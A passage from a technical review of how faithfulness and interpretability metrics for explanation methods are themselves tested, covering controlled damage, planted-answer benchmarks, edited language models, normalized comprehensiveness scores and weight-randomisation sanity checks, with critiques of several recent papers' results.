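A low diagnosticity can be just as hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the explanations. In the ROAR experiments on photographs, several popular gradient methods did worse than a random choice of pixels. If that result is right, a metric that correctly scores these methods below random will have a low diagnosticity. The guarantee about ε does not help here, because it is useful only if ε is small.

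### Controlled damage

A harder test is to damage an explanation by a known amount and check whether its score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran this test on six metrics with tabular data. They report that infidelity failed the test when the explanation was permuted, and that complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one.

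The result for complexity and sparseness is unsurprising, because neither metric uses the model. They measure only how concentrated the attributions are, using entropy and the Gini index (a measure of inequality). Deleting everything except the largest attribution would give a perfect complexity score. Infidelity's failure matters more, because that metric is supposed to compare an explanation with the model's behaviour.

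One of the six metrics, their own, adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to the features and measures how well the total predicts the model's output on new data. An explanation with many wrong effects should predict badly. But the metric can only use additive effects, so describing an interaction can't improve an explanation's score.

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test metrics by disturbing the input or the network instead of the explanation. Their software, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or multiplies the network's weights by random numbers close to 1 or far from it. It then explains the prediction again and scores the new explanation with the metric. A good metric's score should barely change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class the same, but should change a lot after a disruptive one, which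 alters the predicted class.

It then averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

- After minor changes, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after. A high p-value means the test found little difference.
- After disruptive changes, 1 minus the same p-value.
- After minor changes, the share of explanation methods that keep their rank.
- After disruptive changes, the share of scores that get worse.

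These are some of the results on ImageNet photographs, averaged over changes to the input and changes to the weights. The last row is what one would expect from a metric that returned random numbers, given that the test ranked three explanation methods:

| Metric | Ranks kept after minor changes | Scores worse after disruptive changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
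| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Sparseness | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Pointing Game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation scores are hardly distinguishable from random numbers here. Noise too faint to change the prediction still changed how the metric ranked the three methods. This fits its inventors' earlier warning that an estimate from a sample of feature sets may be inaccurate, and more samples might improve it. Pixel Flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, did much better.

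The Pointing Game checks whether the highest attribution falls inside an outline of the object. Its scores hardly changed under disruption, which Hedström and colleagues attribute to outlines so large that almost any explanation scores a hit. Because the only possible scores are a hit or a miss, many comparisons will also tie, and ties count against the metric here too.

The p-values make the overall score harder to interpret. If a minor change has no systematic effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even a good metric averages about 0.5 on the first number. A tiny shift in the same direction on every image gives a p-value near zero. This probably explains why complexity scored only 0.17 for resilience to faint noise in the input, although it kept every explanation method in the same rank.

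Hedström and colleagues say that MetaQuantus tests reliability, not validity. It is also unclear whether a valid metric should pass. For example, if a linear model's attributions equal its weights, scrambling the weights and explaining the model again produces attributions that equal the new weights and are just as correct. Faithfulness correlation is a perfect 1 both times, as it should be, but MetaQuantus counts the lack of a drop as a failure.

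Damaging the explanation while leaving the model unchanged avoids this problem, because the damaged explanation is worse by construction. The missing-label and extra-label checks for neuron explanations, described earlier, have the same advantage.

### Planted answers

Researchers can test a metric on a fully correct explanation if they plant the answer themselves. Early benchmarks planted answers in the data. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models on data constructed so that the relative importance of certain features was known in advance, then compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Some methods tended to overcredit less important features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets to make a trained model rely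 on chosen features. They found deficiencies in saliency maps (attributions drawn over an image), rationales and attention.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images by Hesse and colleagues, lets researchers remove a beak or a wing from the picture, measure how the network responds, and compare the explanation with that response. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the use of planted answers to tabular data and time series.

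A network may not use a clue planted in its training data as intended. Suppose every picture of a horse has a watermark in one corner. A network might learn to recognise horses from the whole watermark, from one letter of it, or partly from the horse. If an explanation highlights one letter, a benchmark that compares explanations with the whole watermark will give it a lower score, even if the network used only that letter.

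Building the model by hand, or using one simple enough to read, removes this doubt. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) trained decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, on artificial pictures of circles, squares and crosses. Each question was about a single pixel. For each picture, the explanation listed the pixels on the path from the first question to the prediction, weighted by how mixed the training labels were at each step.

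They reasoned that these explanations were perfect, so a sound metric should give them a perfect score. They tested faithfulness correlation, single-feature faithfulness, infidelity and a version of AOPC that removes regions. None of the four gave a perfect score, and the best was off by 30%. They concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a tree tests whether pixel A is bright and outputs 1 if it is. If not, it tests pixel B in the same way. When both pixels are bright, the path contains only A, but darkening A leaves the output at 1 because B is still bright. The correct explanation therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, as in the earlier OR model. The weights are also a problem because they describe the training data and may not match each pixel's effect on this output.

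The experiment also contains no wrong explanations, so it can't show whether any of the metrics scores a wrong explanation higher than a correct one. Its results show that a correct explanation can get an imperfect score, which was already true of AOPC on a four-feature linear model. A metric that gave 0.7 to every correct explanation and 0.2 to every wrong one would fail this test, even though it would be very useful.

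### Unit tests for explanations

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides unit tests for explanation methods, using small hand-built neural networks that each have one kind of behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another. In a second, one feature determines how much weight another receives. Others compute AND and OR. The benchmark compares each method's attributions with the expected ones, so it grades explanation methods directly and does not test faithfulness metrics.

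Researchers could still use the same networks to test metrics, and one of the behaviours shows how a metric could fail. In some models, a value of zero is important evidence. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a severe heart condition as 1.0 if the heart rate is 0, and as 0.1 otherwise. For a patient with a heart rate of 0, the correct explanation is the heart rate. If the removal operator sets features to zero, removing the heart rate leaves the estimate unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0. If it substitutes an average heart rate, the estimate drops to 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.9.

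Lee and colleagues mostly derived the benchmark's expected attributions by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, and recording the effect. These attributions are exact under that definition, but they favor explanation methods that use the same baseline.

Planted answers are especially useful for exposing mistakes in software. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. On a network with features that cannot affect the predicted class, a popular library's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, where a perfect method would get 0. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting that step reduced the error to 0.

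### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, which makes it possible to check whether a method that does well on a hand-built network also does well on a trained one. These are the average squared errors on two of the tests:

| Explanation method | Interacting features: hand-built | Interacting features: trained | Cancelling features: hand-built | Cancelling features: trained |
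|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

(Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways to estimate SHAP values.)

KernelSHAP was the worst of the four throughout. Integrated gradients was perfect on the hand-built network with interacting features but had no advantage over Shapley value sampling on the trained one. With cancelling features, it had three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network and about the same error on the trained one. The results with interacting features varied a lot between runs, so small differences in those columns mean little.

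Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network for cancelling features is unusually hard for gradient methods. In that network, cancellation sets the hidden layer's gradients to zero, while a trained network probably spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. If so, a method's result on a hand-built network, pass or fail, doesn't always carry over to trained networks.

The errors on trained networks are also ambiguous, because a trained network only approximates the planted function. An attribution may describe the network correctly and still differ from the expected answer. The same problem affects the benchmark's image tests, which place a shape on a textured background. When the background gave no clue to the label, more than 90% of the attributions for a convolutional network fell on the shape, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer. The test cannot show whether the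 transformer used the background more or its attributions were less accurate.

For text, they fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. One version did so very reliably, and an explanation method that deletes one word at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger word. In a less reliable version, the same method put only 8% there. The five explanation methods ranked in the same order for both versions, which is some evidence that rankings can carry over even if the scores don't.

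*AttributionLab* (2023) defends fully synthetic tests as a way to examine explanation methods before deployment, while conceding that the settings may look primitive compared with real networks. This use seems reasonable for explanation methods, but there is less evidence to support it for metrics, because none of these experiments tested whether a metric that picks the correct explanation of a hand-built network also does so for a trained one.

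### Editing what a language model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test metrics for written explanations, such as the reasoning a chatbot gives before or after its answer. They plant answers in existing large language models. The wrong explanations had to read as well as the right ones, because random text would be too easy to reject.

Their method, Causal Diagnosticity, makes two edited versions of one model that should give the same answer for different reasons:

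1. Tell the first version that Rihanna is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer.
2. Ask both whether Rihanna is a singer. Both should answer no.
3. Write one explanation that says she is a researcher and another that says she is a lawyer.
4. Score both explanations on the first version. The metric succeeds if it gives the researcher explanation the higher score.

They used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type, and answering questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, they edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt. They tested seven metrics:

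- Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. If the answer hardly changes, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.
- CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.
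- Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
- Counterfactual edits inserts a random word into the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

These are the diagnosticities on two of the tasks, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma |
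|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

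Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It scored above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, but only five of those eight results were statistically significant, and none was higher than 0.61. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. The filler tokens metric had the highest score in the table for one model but did much worse than chance on the same task for the other, so it cannot be used to compare how faithfully the two models explain themselves.

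The scores near zero are mostly due to ties. Simulatability and counterfactual edits have only a few possible values, so they usually score both explanations the same. Counterfactual edits probably ties every time because both explanations were written in advance, and neither would mention a word chosen at random later. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of filler tokens, its score on Qwen's fact-checking task fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. That is true under their scoring rule, but counting a tie as half a success instead of a failure would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

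Larger models did not consistently help. Across Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

### What if the edit fails?

All of this depends on the edits working. If an edit doesn't take effect, the supposedly faithful explanation may misdescribe the model. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half the time on analogies, probably because those edits contradicted very well-known facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

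CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on analogies for Gemma, the highest score in the experiment, and 0.318 for Qwen. Neither score is strong evidence of how well CC-SHAP works, because the "faithful" and "unfaithful" labels for this task may often be wrong.

Even a successful check is weak evidence. If the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, the model will assign a high probability to a sentence repeating this, whether or not it used the fact to answer. In the counting task, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit, so a model could ignore the edit and still answer as expected.

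The editing method also affects the scores. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. On fact-checking, the two sets of eight scores had a correlation of 0.91, and the paper concludes that the choice of editing method makes little difference. But this agreement comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which scored close to zero both times. Without them, the correlation is −0.37. Filler tokens lost its best result, falling from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT.

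Causal Diagnosticity is still a much harder test than one that uses random numbers, because both explanations are fluent and relevant. It also doesn't assume that any explanation method works. Its results don't apply to comprehensiveness or the other attribution metrics, which it did not test.

### Agreement with people

Another way to check a metric is to ask people whether they agree with it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) does this for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, the model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled of fish.

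They showed 85 such explanations to 167 people, each of whom rated 12. The explanations concerned mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and the models were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. People rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared the average with seven automatic metrics, such as the number of features changed and the distance from the original case.

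Only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings across all 85 explanations. It measures how much closer the altered case lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, while those of the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in size. Combining the metrics did not help, as even the best type of prediction model did worse on average than guessing the mean rating.

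The correlations also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics of how much the explanation changed had negative correlations with the ratings, some as strong as −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But 1 on the rating scale meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", so unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, the correlations imply the opposite preferences. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to detect strong correlations but not moderate ones.

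These ratings measure plausibility, so they cannot show whether a metric detects faithfulness. Participants saw the original case and the altered one in a table and had no way to examine the model. The only way to check a counterfactual is to see whether it changes the model's prediction, and the researchers kept only those that did. The explanations people rated poorly were therefore as correct about the model's response as the ones they rated highly.

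## Can one model's comprehensiveness score be compared with another's?

Even if a metric ranks correct explanations above wrong ones on every model, it may give two models' correct explanations different scores. Edin and colleagues found this problem in comprehensiveness when it is computed as an AOPC, the average drop in the model's score over successive removals.

### Two correct explanations, two scores

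Take the linear model from earlier, 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, and a second one, 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, which ignores x₁. Both output 1.0 when all four features are 1, and in both cases the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the features in order of those attributions gives these drops:

| Features removed | Drop, first model | Drop, second model |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
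| two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, so the gap of 0.15 comes from the models. The second model gets most of its output from x₃ and loses it when x₃ is removed first, while the first model's output is spread over more features. Sufficiency, where lower is better, has the same problem, since the best possible scores are 0.50 for the first model and 0.35 for the second.

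The gap is large enough that a wrong explanation of the second model can outscore the perfect explanation of the first. If an explanation of the second model wrongly ranks x₄ above x₃, for example, the drops become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775. Subtracting a random baseline would not remove the gap, because a random order averages 0.625 on both models.

The second model is arguably easier to explain, since a single feature accounts for 70% of its output. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property, but they want researchers to measure it separately, using entropy. That seems right, because if a new training technique turned the first model into the second, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.75 to 0.90, and most readers would conclude that the explanations had become more accurate.

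Interactions between features can move the scores even further. Scores for 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) range from 0.325 to 0.60, depending on the ranking. Replacing OR with AND changes the range to 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst possible ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

### Rescaling to the possible range

Carton and colleagues warned in 2020 against comparing these scores across models without care. On five of their six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency scores with RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than with logistic regression or a random forest. They proposed dividing comprehensiveness by the total drop in the model's score from the full input to a blank one, s(x) − s(blank), which takes one extra run of the model.

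This corrects for a model that favours one answer regardless of the input. On a fact-checking dataset, rationales had scored higher on comprehensiveness for refuted claims than for supported ones, and the correction removed most of the difference. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) still uses the method, applying it to a classifier of human rights cases with a fully masked text as the blank input.

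Dividing by the total drop does nothing for the two linear models, because the total is 1.0 for both. Edin and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could reach on that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

For the first model, the limits are 0.50 and 0.75, so the correct explanation scores (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1. For the second, the limits are 0.35 and 0.90, and the correct explanation also scores 1. The explanation that swapped x₃ and x₄ scores 0.77.

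The formula above follows the algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper. The paper's printed equation, even in the version published in 2025, has the upper limit in the numerator where the lower limit should be. It would give a perfect explanation a score of 0 and the worst possible one a score of −1.

### Finding the limits

The exact method tries every ordering of the features, which means 24 orderings for four features and 479 million for twelve. A faster exact method should be possible, because those 479 million orderings involve only 4,096 different altered inputs, one for each subset of the features. Even the faster method would be hopeless for a 100-word text, which has more than 10³⁰ subsets.

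For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the B most promising partial orderings:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each ordering in the beam with every feature it does not yet contain, and run the model on each result.
3. Add up the drops so far and keep the B orderings with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until the orderings contain every feature, then divide the best total by the number of features.

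This gives the upper limit. A second search keeps the lowest totals and gives the lower limit. They choose B by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stop changing.

A narrow beam can miss the true limit when features interact. In the OR model, no single removal changes the output, so a search with B = 1 might start with x₃. It would then choose x₄, which gives an immediate drop of 0.3, and end with an upper limit of 0.40. The true limit is 0.60, which requires removing x₁ and x₂ first. With the wrong limit, the best explanation would get a "normalized" score of 3.7. Edin and colleagues suspect that such interactions are why AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000 when 5 was enough for their other datasets.

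The search needs roughly B × N² runs of the model for N features, compared with N runs for an ordinary AOPC. For a typical AG-News text of 37 words, that is about 1.4 million runs instead of 37. With B = 5 and an A100 data-centre GPU, the search took about a minute for BERT on a text of 100 features and about ten minutes on a text of 512 tokens. A thousand texts of that length would take a week. But the limits don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can reuse them for every explanation method they test on the same model and texts.

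### Twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested normalization on twelve public language models based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 or DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each model had already been fine-tuned on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST2 for review sentiment, AG-News for news topics, and SNLI for the relation between two sentences. The researchers used eight attribution methods to explain the models' predictions.

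The average upper limits mentioned earlier, 0.8 for the BERT model trained on Yelp and 0.3 for the RoBERTa model trained on IMDB, come from an exhaustive search on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The models differ in both architecture and training data, and the RoBERTa model was classifying a kind of review it was not trained on. The comparison therefore shows that limits can differ greatly but does not show the cause.

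On longer texts, they measured how much normalization changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
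| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalization changes the AG-News ranking of models by comprehensiveness the most, with a correlation of only 0.25 between the raw and normalized rankings. For explanation methods, the correlation is 0.90. But only three of the twelve models were trained on AG-News, and with three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

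On the three review datasets, normalization hardly changed how the models ranked on comprehensiveness, though it changed their ranking on sufficiency a good deal. Edin and colleagues say the model rankings were less stable than the method rankings on every dataset, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception.

They suggest that normalization matters less for long texts because a model ignores most of the words. Once the few important words are gone, removing more words doesn't change the drop, so most of the values in the average are the same. The best possible comprehensiveness therefore approaches the total drop, and the best possible sufficiency approaches zero, for any model.

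Normalization can never change how two methods rank on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. It can change their ranking on average, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Suppose the possible scores run from 0 to 0.1 on one text and from 0 to 0.8 on another:

| | First text | Second text | Raw average | Normalized average |
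|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Method B ranks higher on the raw scores, but method A ranks higher on the normalized ones. Edin and colleagues say that researchers can skip normalization when comparing methods on one model, but add that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

Edin and colleagues are much firmer about comparisons between models. The eleven earlier studies that compared unnormalized scores include work on self-explaining architectures, training for robustness, and unfamiliar data. One is by Hase and colleagues, whose paper itself warns about such comparisons. Edin and colleagues did not repeat any of these studies with normalized scores, so it is unknown how many of the conclusions would change. They also recommend normalizing when two models differ only in their random seed. This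 follows from the toy examples, but their experiments included no such pair.

### Where normalization falls short

Both linear models score 1 after normalization, but models with interactions don't always. In the AND model, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, so SHAP gives them equal attributions of 0.35 each, and it gives x₃ and x₄ 0.15 each. Removing the features in that order produces an AOPC of 0.85. Reaching the upper limit of 0.925 requires removing one feature from each pair first, which means ranking x₃ above x₂. An explanation that gives x₁ and x₂ equal attributions can't produce that ranking. SHAP therefore gets a normalized score of 0.73 on the AND model, although the same attributions score 1 on the OR model.

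After normalization, a random order averages 0.67 on the AND model and 0.33 on the OR model. A score of 0.5 would therefore be worse than chance on the AND model and better than chance on the OR model. Normalization gives the scales the same endpoints, but chance performance can still differ between models.

Normalization also magnifies trivial mistakes when the range is narrow. A linear model with weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 has limits of 0.6325 and 0.6175. Swapping the first and last features in the best ranking lowers the normalized score from 1 to 0, although their weights differ by only 0.02. If all four weights were equal, the limits would be equal too and the normalized score would be undefined.

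The removal operator also still matters, because the search uses it to find the limits. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, as if it made little difference whether the important or the unimportant words were replaced first. They suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts GPT-2 whichever word it replaces. Rescaling the scores can't recover information about word importance that the test didn't collect.

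Large gaps between models also remain after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method was DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the components of a transformer. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the BERT model and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. All the other methods also did substantially worse on the RoBERTa model.

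Edin and colleagues suggest that this model violates assumptions that explanation methods share, such as that features contribute independently, but they did not test this. Judging by the AND and OR models, another possibility is that chance performance is lower for the RoBERTa model, in which case part of the gap would come from the scale and not from the explanations. A third possibility is that RoBERTa reacts differently to mask tokens.

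### Datasets with more features

The number of features can also affect a score. If a linear model gives equal weight to N features, every ordering has an AOPC of (N + 1)/2N, which is 0.625 for four features and 0.505 for a hundred. Saifullah and colleagues avoid this effect by removing an equal percentage of the features at each step, so that every input has the same number of steps. With four steps, the four-feature and hundred-feature models would both score 0.625. Even with the same number of steps, a model that relies mostly on one feature would score higher than one that spreads its reliance across many.

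Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, looked for such effects across 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) on each dataset, then scored LIME, SHAP and single-feature removal with five metrics. All five metrics correlated positively with the number of features, but the correlations were mostly weak to moderate.

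The strongest correlation, 0.71, was for complexity, the entropy of the attributions. At least part of this is built into the metric, because the maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for the smallest dataset and 7.5 for the largest. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would show how much of the correlation remains.

Of the five metrics, selectivity is the closest to comprehensiveness. It measures how quickly the output falls as features are removed in order of importance, and a lower score is better. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by F1-score, a measure of predictive performance. The average selectivity of the three explanation methods differed by at most 0.05 within each group, but ranged from about 0.28 to 0.64 across groups. Selectivity therefore depended far more on the model and the dataset than on the explanation method. The best-performing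 models had the lowest scores. Pereira and colleagues interpret this as a smaller change in output, but by their own definition a low score means the output fell faster.

### When the model is very confident

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, report that a removal score stopped separating good explanations from bad ones on an overfitted model, meaning one that has memorised its training data. They predicted levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features, and audited explanations of 30 predictions. Their score replaces the top k features with average values:

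fidelity = 1 − |s(x) − s(x without the top k)| / |s(x)|

These are some of the results:

| Model and method | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

Ralinirina and colleagues say that a fidelity near 1 means the top features matter, but by their formula it means that replacing those features hardly changed the output. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's output by less than 2%, while replacing SHAP's changed it by 16%. The paper takes LIME's fidelity of 0.984 as evidence that LIME had found important features, but the score suggests that it had not.

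The paper attributes XGBoost's flat scores to overfitting and overconfidence. The evidence for overfitting is weak, because the model also separated the classes almost perfectly on test data. A simpler, more strongly regularized version did slightly better on the test data, and its scores were just as flat, falling only from 0.715 to 0.712 with SHAP. Overconfidence is more plausible, since probabilities near 0 or 1 respond little to small changes in the evidence. But the paper says overconfidence should push fidelity close to 1, and the scores were 0.62.

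The flat scores could also mean that both methods succeeded. If XGBoost relied on only two or three features and both methods found them, replacing the top three would have the same effect as replacing 82. Scoring a random ranking would have helped to decide between these explanations. Three features chosen at random from 83 would usually miss the important ones, so the random ranking's fidelity should be much higher than 0.62 unless the metric had stopped working.

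### Pruned language models

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) compare unnormalized comprehensiveness across models in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, although two of the researchers also worked on normalized AOPC. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models, one layer at a time, and scored LIME and SHAP explanations on eight datasets. They conclude that this pruning often makes explanations less faithful, even where the models stay accurate.

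After 12 layers were removed from Mistral 7B, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.344 to 0.195, and accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence may explain part of such declines. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before pruning and 0.6 afterwards, and 0.5 either way when the input is blank, removing the whole text lowers the probability by 0.4 before pruning but only by 0.1 afterwards. Comprehensiveness would therefore probably fall even if the explanation were just as accurate.

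Comprehensiveness can also rise as a model gets worse. On SST2, removing 16 layers from Llama-3 8B cut its accuracy from 78% to 49%, about chance for two classes, but raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.105 to 0.238. Using the raw score to measure how well a model can be explained would therefore rank the pruned model above the original.

The explanations' agreement with words that people had marked as relevant changed much less than comprehensiveness did. Tropeano and colleagues infer that the pruned models relied less on those words while the ranking of the words stayed similar. If so, comprehensiveness fell because the model changed, and the fall does not show that LIME became less accurate. Normalized scores would help to distinguish a change in the model from a loss of accuracy in LIME, but a beam search with B = 5 takes about 50,000 model runs on a 100-token prompt, and the unnormalized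 experiments had already used more than 6,000 GPU hours.

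## Do interpretability scores tell a trained network from a random one?

If a score measures how well researchers can interpret what a network has learned, it should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the score again. This is a harder control than random attributions, which ignore both the input and the network. A network with random weights keeps the original's architecture and still processes the input, so its activations differ between images of a bird and a car. Explanations of it can therefore look sensible even though it has learned nothing.

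### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods by computing saliency maps for trained image classifiers, randomising the weights and computing the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In the main version, they randomised the output layer first and worked down towards the input, in 17 steps for Inception v3. They also tried randomising each layer on its own.

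The results fell into three groups:

- Gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer, changed a lot and passed.
- Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. It failed, as did a method that combines it with GradCAM.
- For integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

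Ignoring signs can make a trained network's map look more like a random network's. Suppose an image has six pixels, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the trained network's gradients for the last two are −2 and 1. Multiplying by the input gives (0, 0, 0, 0, −2, 1). If random weights change those two gradients to 1 and 3, the new map is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3). The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.2 with signs and 0.92 without them. Most of the agreement without signs comes from the image's zero pixels, which give zeros in the map for any network.

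Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training set but did no better than guessing on new images. The integrated gradients maps for these networks still showed recognisable digits, so a person could easily have mistaken the maps for explanations of a working classifier.

The architecture partly explains why some maps failed the test. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a plain region but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector.

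### What a changed map proves

The randomisation test can reject a method that ignores the weights, but a large change in the map doesn't show that the method is good. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on a removal test, which replaced the 30 highest-rated regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy.

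They traced part of the conflict to SSIM, a common measure of how similar two images are. For patches A and B of two maps, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

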